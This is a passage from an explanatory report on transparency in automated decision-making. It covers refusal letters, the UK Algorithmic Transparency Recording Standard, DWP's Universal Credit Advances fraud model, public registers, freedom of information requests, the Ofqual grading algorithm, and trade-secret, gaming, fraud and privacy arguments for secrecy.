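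The applicant may also want to talk to someone. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, found that people wanted help understanding and contesting a decision. In *Humans in the contestability loop designing for social counselors*, counsellors who help people with such problems wanted explanations to be concise, easy to understand and sensitive to the emotional impact on their clients. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, add that people need to know the rationale behind a decision to contest it, so the person the applicant talks to must be able to say why the lender counts missed payments.

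The first page of the lender's letter might then read:

> We have refused your loan application. A computer made this decision. You scored 370 and needed 400.
>
> Please check these facts. You earn £30,000. You missed two payments in the last year. You have lived at your address for three years.
>
> If any of these is wrong, or there was a special reason for the missed payments, call [number]. A person will look at your case again. Someone else can call for you.
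>
> If the facts are right, you can apply again after [date], when one of the missed payments will be more than a year old. If nothing else has changed, you will score 410. That is enough under our present rules.

A second page could give the points for each fact, the source of the payment record, the other changes that would have been enough and the lender's reasons for its rules. Before using the letter, the lender should test it on people like its customers by asking what they would check, what they could do next and what the letter leaves out. The wording has failed if most readers can't answer, even if they say it is clear.

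The evidence is weakest for children and for people who struggle to read. Shymanski and colleagues recruited only adults, as did the study of counterfactual ranges, in which all but three of the 236 participants had a degree. Wording that works for graduates on a survey website may fail for someone who reads with difficulty or in a second language. An organisation that makes decisions about such people, or about teenagers applying for a college place, has to test its own explanations, which might include a phone call or a short recording.

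### Who carries the burden

An applicant who receives a good letter still has to find proof, make a call and perhaps argue with a reviewer, at a time when she may be short of money. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, two British technology law scholars, argued in 2017 that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use individual rights of this kind. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to information gives the illusion of a remedy. The people automated systems refuse most often may also be the least able to challenge a refusal. Successful appeals could then come mainly from confident, well-educated applicants, and the remaining errors would fall more heavily on everyone else.

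Public attitudes partly support the objection. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), a report on government research with the public, found that people became more interested after seeing examples of algorithms in public services, but still thought they were unlikely to use the information in daily life.

The usual reply is that applicants don't have to act alone. The counsellors thought explanations could help them find grounds for a challenge and talk to their clients about it. An adviser who sees 30 letters from one lender can notice a pattern that no single applicant could, such as a credit agency repeatedly recording on-time payments as missed. A regulator can act on such a pattern for everyone, as the Dutch authority did after 171 French drivers complained about Uber.

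The reply works only if the letters reach advisers and regulators who have the money and staff to take cases on. It also does little for people who read the refusal, assume it is right and throw it away. The lender could help such people without waiting for a complaint by rechecking the payment record before refusing anyone over a single missed payment, and by correcting the same mistake in other customers' files whenever a customer wins an appeal.

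## What is published about AI systems, and what may be kept secret?

A refusal letter explains one decision to one person, so advisers, journalists and voters who want to know which AI systems a public body runs, and how well they work, depend on what it publishes. The UK government has a standard form for publishing this information, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). Organisations that withhold details usually argue that disclosure would give away trade secrets, help people cheat, weaken security or expose other people's data.

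### The UK's recording standard

A public body completes one ATRS record for each tool, and the government puts the records on its website, GOV.UK. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* uses the two tiers that the government's 2021 research with the public recommended. The first is a short description, and the second has detailed fields on:

- who owns the tool, and any outside supplier
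- what the tool does, what it replaced and what alternatives the body considered
- how it fits into a decision, how staff review its output and how people can appeal
- the type of model, its inputs and outputs, and its performance
- the data used to develop and run it
- its risks, and any impact assessments

The standard was voluntary until February 2024, when the government made it compulsory for all its departments through policy, not an act of Parliament. The requirement also applies to government agencies that serve the public or regularly deal with it, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages other public bodies, such as councils, to take part. Police forces are also exempt, and had submitted only two records when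 the science department answered a freedom of information request (DSIT, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*).

A tool needs a record if it deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect people. Scoring or sorting cases for a human counts as significant influence, so the standard covers many systems that the UK's duty to inform individuals doesn't. A tool's use matters more than its technology. For example, software that turns handwriting into text needs a record if it reads application forms, because it might misread some people's writing and harm their chances, but not if it digitises an archive. The standard covers pilots but not models that only inform general policy.

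Officials may leave out whatever the law would let them withhold if someone made a freedom of information request for the complete record. Under the policy, a vaguer description is preferable to a blank field, and it should be unusual for a body to publish nothing at all.

Departments were slow to comply. Computer Weekly reported that in March 2024 the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, found that only eight of 32 bodies said they "always or usually" followed the standard, and that the list had seven records. A year later, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised slow progress on transparency in *Use of AI in Government* (2025). Envirotec's *Significant challenges obstruct plans to use AI to support the public sector* (2025) says only a handful of records had appeared by January 2025.

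Publication then sped up. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. Departments have published more since, although a minister gave Parliament the oddly low figure of "over 36" that November, as Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025) shows. These totals don't measure compliance, which also depends on how many tools should have a record. The government could publish that number, because departments have had to list their tools for the rollout.

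The total also combines different kinds of tools. Of 50 entries on the government's list, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, most are chatbots, calculators, or tools that transcribe, search, summarise or draft text. Far fewer assess individuals. One example is a fraud model at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits.

### One record in detail

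People who claim Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. A machine-learning model scores these requests for fraud risk. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published a record of the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, in December 2025.

| What a claimant might ask | What DWP discloses |
|---|---|
| What is the model for? | Finding the requests with the highest risk of fraud before DWP pays |
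| Who decides? | An employee, who reviews the available information |
| Which facts count against me? | Only that the model uses "real-time UC claim data" and "claim characteristics" |
| How well does it work? | It is about three times as effective as checking requests at random |
| How many people does it affect? | Withheld |
| What data did DWP train it on? | Past outcomes of advances; the details are withheld |
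| Will it delay my money? | By a median of one day, if the employee approves a flagged request |
| Can I appeal? | Yes, as with any other payment decision |

DWP also withholds the model's name, version and architecture, and how it cleaned and stored the data.

Readers can't tell from the performance figure what share of the people flagged are legitimate claimants, because DWP's record doesn't give the percentage of randomly chosen requests that employees would refuse as fraudulent. If that rate were 2%, employees would refuse 6% of the requests flagged by a model three times as effective as random selection, so 94 of every 100 people flagged would be legitimate claimants. If the rate were 20%, 40 of every 100 would be legitimate.

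A refused claimant also can't find out whether the model flagged her request. DWP mixes flagged requests with random ones and doesn't tell the employee which is which, or show the score. This sensibly protects against employees simply agreeing with the model, as many participants did in the experiments on AI advice. But it also means that the employee who refuses her request can't explain what part the model played.

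The record links to a separate fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which is much more revealing. For each group, DWP compared how often the model flagged requests with how often employees then refused them. The model was more likely to flag people who weren't UK nationals, but employees were no more likely to refuse them once flagged. Suppose the model flagged ten in every 100 foreign nationals and five in every 100 UK nationals, and employees refused 30% of the flagged requests in both groups. Seven in every 100 foreign nationals would then face an extra check on a legitimate request, compared with 3.5 in every 100 UK nationals.

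The model also flagged people in some age groups more often but was right about them less often. DWP concluded that the model wasn't working as well as expected for these groups and decided to retrain it while keeping it in use. Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could test, because too few of the people flagged had answered its equality questions. In the record itself, DWP repeats its conclusion that there are "minimal concerns" and leaves out the disparities, so anyone who doesn't follow the link will miss them.

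### Registers in the Netherlands and the EU

The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022, after the tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring system. The register has more than 1,000 entries from ministries, municipalities, provinces and water boards, and many describe simple rules instead of machine learning. The form also asks for each system's legal basis, which DWP's record doesn't give. The number of entries doesn't show how complete the register is or how informative each entry is.

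The AI Act creates an EU-wide database where providers must register the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Public authorities must also register their use of these systems, but private deployers don't have to. So if the invented lender bought its scoring system from another company, the applicant might find the system in the database but not the lender's name. Entries for police, migration and border systems are in a section closed to the public.

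A provider can decide that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from the strict rules for high-risk systems. It still has to register the system in the EU database, which gives outsiders a chance to spot a doubtful claim. In 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing this duty, but the 2026 omnibus kept it and reduced the information that providers must enter. The classification of high-risk systems doesn't apply until December 2027, so the public is unlikely to learn much from the database before then.

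The AI Act and the UK GDPR require organisations to give people notices, but people have to look for all these registers themselves, and few will. Open Government Partnership reports that members of the public liked the idea of published records but mainly wanted specialists to scrutinise them on their behalf. A register can therefore be useful even if hardly any claimants read it, provided its entries are detailed enough for specialists to criticise.

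### Model cards and system cards

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card in 2018 as a short summary of a model's intended uses, its limits and its accuracy for different groups. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now release system cards with their main language models. These can contain hundreds of pages of test results on subjects such as cyberattacks and deception.

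Researchers and business customers rely on system cards, but few lay people could. The cards also describe a model before anyone uses it for a particular purpose. If the invented lender used a language model to assess applications, an applicant couldn't learn from the model's system card what instructions the lender had given it, or how often it wrongly refused people like her, because only the lender could publish that information.

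### What freedom of information requests uncover

Anyone can ask a British public body for information it holds, so campaigners can look for systems that are not on any register. Public Law Project, a legal charity, has used such requests to help build its own register of automated tools in government. The register listed over 40 tools when it opened in February 2023, while the official list had fewer than ten.

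People can request information from councils, which don't have to follow the ATRS. Big Brother Watch's *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon*, a civil liberties group's account of its investigations, describes software that scores housing benefit claims to decide how much evidence each claimant must provide. The group obtained risk profiles that the supplier, Xantura, had given to councils. One described high-risk claimants as typically couples aged 35 to 54, many of them out of work or working part-time. According to the group, councils never tell claimants their scores, and many councils don't understand how the software works.

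Big Brother Watch also compared the forecasts for a DWP model with its results. The model selects about 400,000 housing benefit claims a year for councils to review. In a pilot, 68% of the high-risk claims involved an overpayment, but only 34% of the full reviews that followed led to any change in payment. The two measures aren't identical, but the gap is large enough to justify asking DWP for an explanation.

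Disclosure can also clear a system of suspicion. In *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, the campaign group Foxglove concluded that, as far as it could tell, one DWP algorithm was not causing disabled people to be unfairly targeted. Foxglove argued that DWP should have published the facts before using the algorithm.

Requests are a poor substitute for publication, though. The person asking has to suspect that a system exists, and the body can refuse if finding the answer would cost too much. Solicitors Journal's *Lotz v Information Commissioner* describes a 2026 case about an algorithm that set the order for moving people onto Universal Credit. The tribunal found that DWP held more information than it had admitted, but that retrieving it would exceed the cost limit.

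### Publishing a method doesn't make it acceptable

On 13 August 2020, the day that A-level students in England received their grades, the exams regulator Ofqual published a report of more than 300 pages on the algorithm that had produced them. For each subject at each school, the central calculation was

share getting a grade = past share + r × (expected share this year − expected share in past years)

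The past share came from the school's results in the previous three years. The two expected shares, one for this year's students and one for those before them, were based on each group's results in earlier exams. The fraction r was the proportion of this year's students who had earlier results. Suppose 5% of a school's students used to get the top grade, and the expected share had risen from 6% to 8%. If every student had earlier results, about 7% would get the top grade this year. In a group of 100, those would be the seven students their teachers had ranked highest.

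A student at a school where nobody had recently earned the top grade could therefore miss it, however good her own work was. The calculation also applied in full only to groups of more than 15 students. In groups of five or fewer, students received the grades their teachers had predicted, which were usually higher. Private schools had more of these small groups.

Critics worked all this out from the report, which made them angrier. Students protested, and on 17 August the government abandoned the algorithm's grades except where they were higher than the teachers'. A student who knew the method still had nothing to correct, because her grade depended partly on the results of earlier students at her school. She objected to the rule itself, so explaining it could not resolve her complaint.

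Earlier scrutiny of Ofqual's grading method might have helped. In April 2020 the Royal Statistical Society offered two experts to advise Ofqual, but they weren't willing to sign the confidentiality agreement Ofqual wanted. By the time Ofqual published the full method, students already had their grades, and universities were deciding whom to admit.

### Trade secrets

Companies that sell scoring systems argue that competitors could copy a published formula. Two American cases show that whether a formula may be kept secret depends largely on what it is used for.

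In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had consulted his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending using a secret method. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into his score, and that the score hadn't determined the sentence. But it required reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges of the tool's limits, including the secrecy of its method.

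The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because a person who can check her facts but not the formula can't tell whether the software applied the formula correctly or counted something it shouldn't have. If a typing error made the invented lender's scorecard take off 80 points for each missed payment, the applicant's file would still look accurate.

The Houston school district used secret software to calculate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers with low scores. The teachers' union sued. In 2017 a federal judge let the union proceed with its claim that this denied teachers a fair procedure, because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. The district had admitted that it wouldn't promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because rerunning the calculation could change everyone else's. The district settled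 the case and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify.

The judge accepted that the software company could keep its secrets, but if they prevented a fair hearing, the remedy was to stop the district from using the scores in that way. This approach is the best general reply to the trade secrecy argument because it makes the organisation that wants to use a secret system responsible for the consequences. Similarly, under the ATRS policy, public bodies should make their need for openness clear when they invite bids. Where a secret system is already in use, a court or regulator can examine it privately, as the Court of Justice requires in the EU.

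### Gaming the rules

An organisation may also fear that people who know its rules will adjust their answers to suit. Moritz Hardt and colleagues analysed this in *Strategic Classification* (2016). An organisation announces a rule, and each person then compares the cost of changing her facts with what she would gain from a better result. She makes the change if

value of the better result > cost of the change

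The rule may then predict less well than it did on past data, because the people in that data weren't trying to satisfy it. The harm depends on whether the changes people make also improve the outcome the organisation cares about. Paying bills on time raises a borrower's score and reduces the lender's risk, while lying about an address raises only the score. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan later studied how to design rules that encourage the first kind of effort and not the second.

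| Fact on the invented scorecard | A change that improves only the score | A change that also makes repayment likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Passing off a relative's money as wages | Earning more |
| Missed payments | Taking out another loan to avoid missing one | Budgeting so that she can pay on time |
| Years at current address | Giving a false date, or staying somewhere unsuitable | Probably none |

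Telling the applicant about missed payments is therefore mostly safe, and may benefit the lender. Telling her how her time at her address affects her score is riskier. If she knew that three more years were worth 30 points, she could get the loan by claiming six years instead of three, and would lose nothing by lying unless the lender checked.

But the lender could also protect itself without secrecy, by comparing the date with her credit record or giving less weight to a fact that people can so easily fake. Even if the rule is secret, a broker who submits hundreds of applications can work it out and coach clients, while an honest applicant who applies once won't know it. The lender's case for secrecy is strongest for facts that predict repayment well but are easy to fake and hard to verify.

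### Fraud detection and security

A welfare fraud model comes much closer to meeting those conditions. A fraudster may have invented the whole claim, so they can easily change another detail without making the claim any more genuine. Suppose a model flagged requests whenever three or more people gave the same bank account. If DWP published that rule, a gang would use each account only twice to avoid being flagged, and an honest claimant would gain little from knowing the rule.

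According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the National Audit Office reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims for advances in roughly 18 months, worth £98 million to £147 million. DWP says its model has helped to more than halve the problem.

This argument supports hiding exact inputs and thresholds, but DWP has used it more widely. Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* reports that DWP once refused to publish its fairness analysis of the Advances model, saying this would "allow fraudsters to understand how the model operates". An analysis that later reached the press showed bias, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. DWP then published the July 2025 assessment itself. A fraudster who reads that the model flags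 some age groups too often still doesn't know which answers to change.

DWP's secrecy about scale is also hard to justify. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* put the number of people the Advances model profiled in a year at around one million. DWP could argue that publishing the share of requests it flags would tell criminals their odds of a check. That is a fair reason to withhold the share, but not the number of requests the model scores.

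In April 2022 Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch asked DWP for its data protection impact assessments, which set out the risks of its fraud models. DWP refused, released redacted copies after the Information Commissioner stepped in, and disclosed more during the tribunal hearing in May 2024. The First-tier Tribunal dismissed his appeal almost four years after the request, in *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), so DWP could keep the rest secret.

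The tribunal accepted that small disclosures can add up to a fuller picture, and Hurfurt accepted that details of cybersecurity should stay secret. But the tribunal declined to give significant weight to DWP's opinion. DWP had cited two criminal cases, but there was no sign in either that the fraudsters had known how it processed data. One gang, which falsely claimed £53.9 million, resubmitted rejected claims until they succeeded. Hiding a model's rules does little to stop people who can keep trying, though a department can watch for repeated attempts.

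An independent body can inspect what the public can't see. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens who settled in the UK before Brexit, asked whether the Advances model used nationality as a risk factor. DWP showed it classified information, including during a visit, and the IMA was satisfied that nationality wasn't a factor (IMA, 2026). This finding is consistent with the higher rate of flags for foreign nationals, because the model may use other facts that are more common in their claims. The public can't check the IMA's conclusion, but having it is better than relying on DWP's assurance alone.

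### Other people's data

Publishing the training data for a credit or fraud model would breach people's privacy, because the data consists of real people's records. Removing names may not be enough, since an unusual combination of age, income and postcode can identify someone. Publishing a complex model can carry a similar risk, because researchers can sometimes work out from its behaviour whether a particular person's record was used to train it.

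Privacy is a good reason to withhold individual records, but it rarely justifies withholding general information. The ATRS policy tells departments that concerns about personal data shouldn't normally affect an ATRS record, which describes a tool rather than a person. The invented lender could publish its refusal rates by age group without revealing anyone's missed payments, as long as it combined groups with only a few members.
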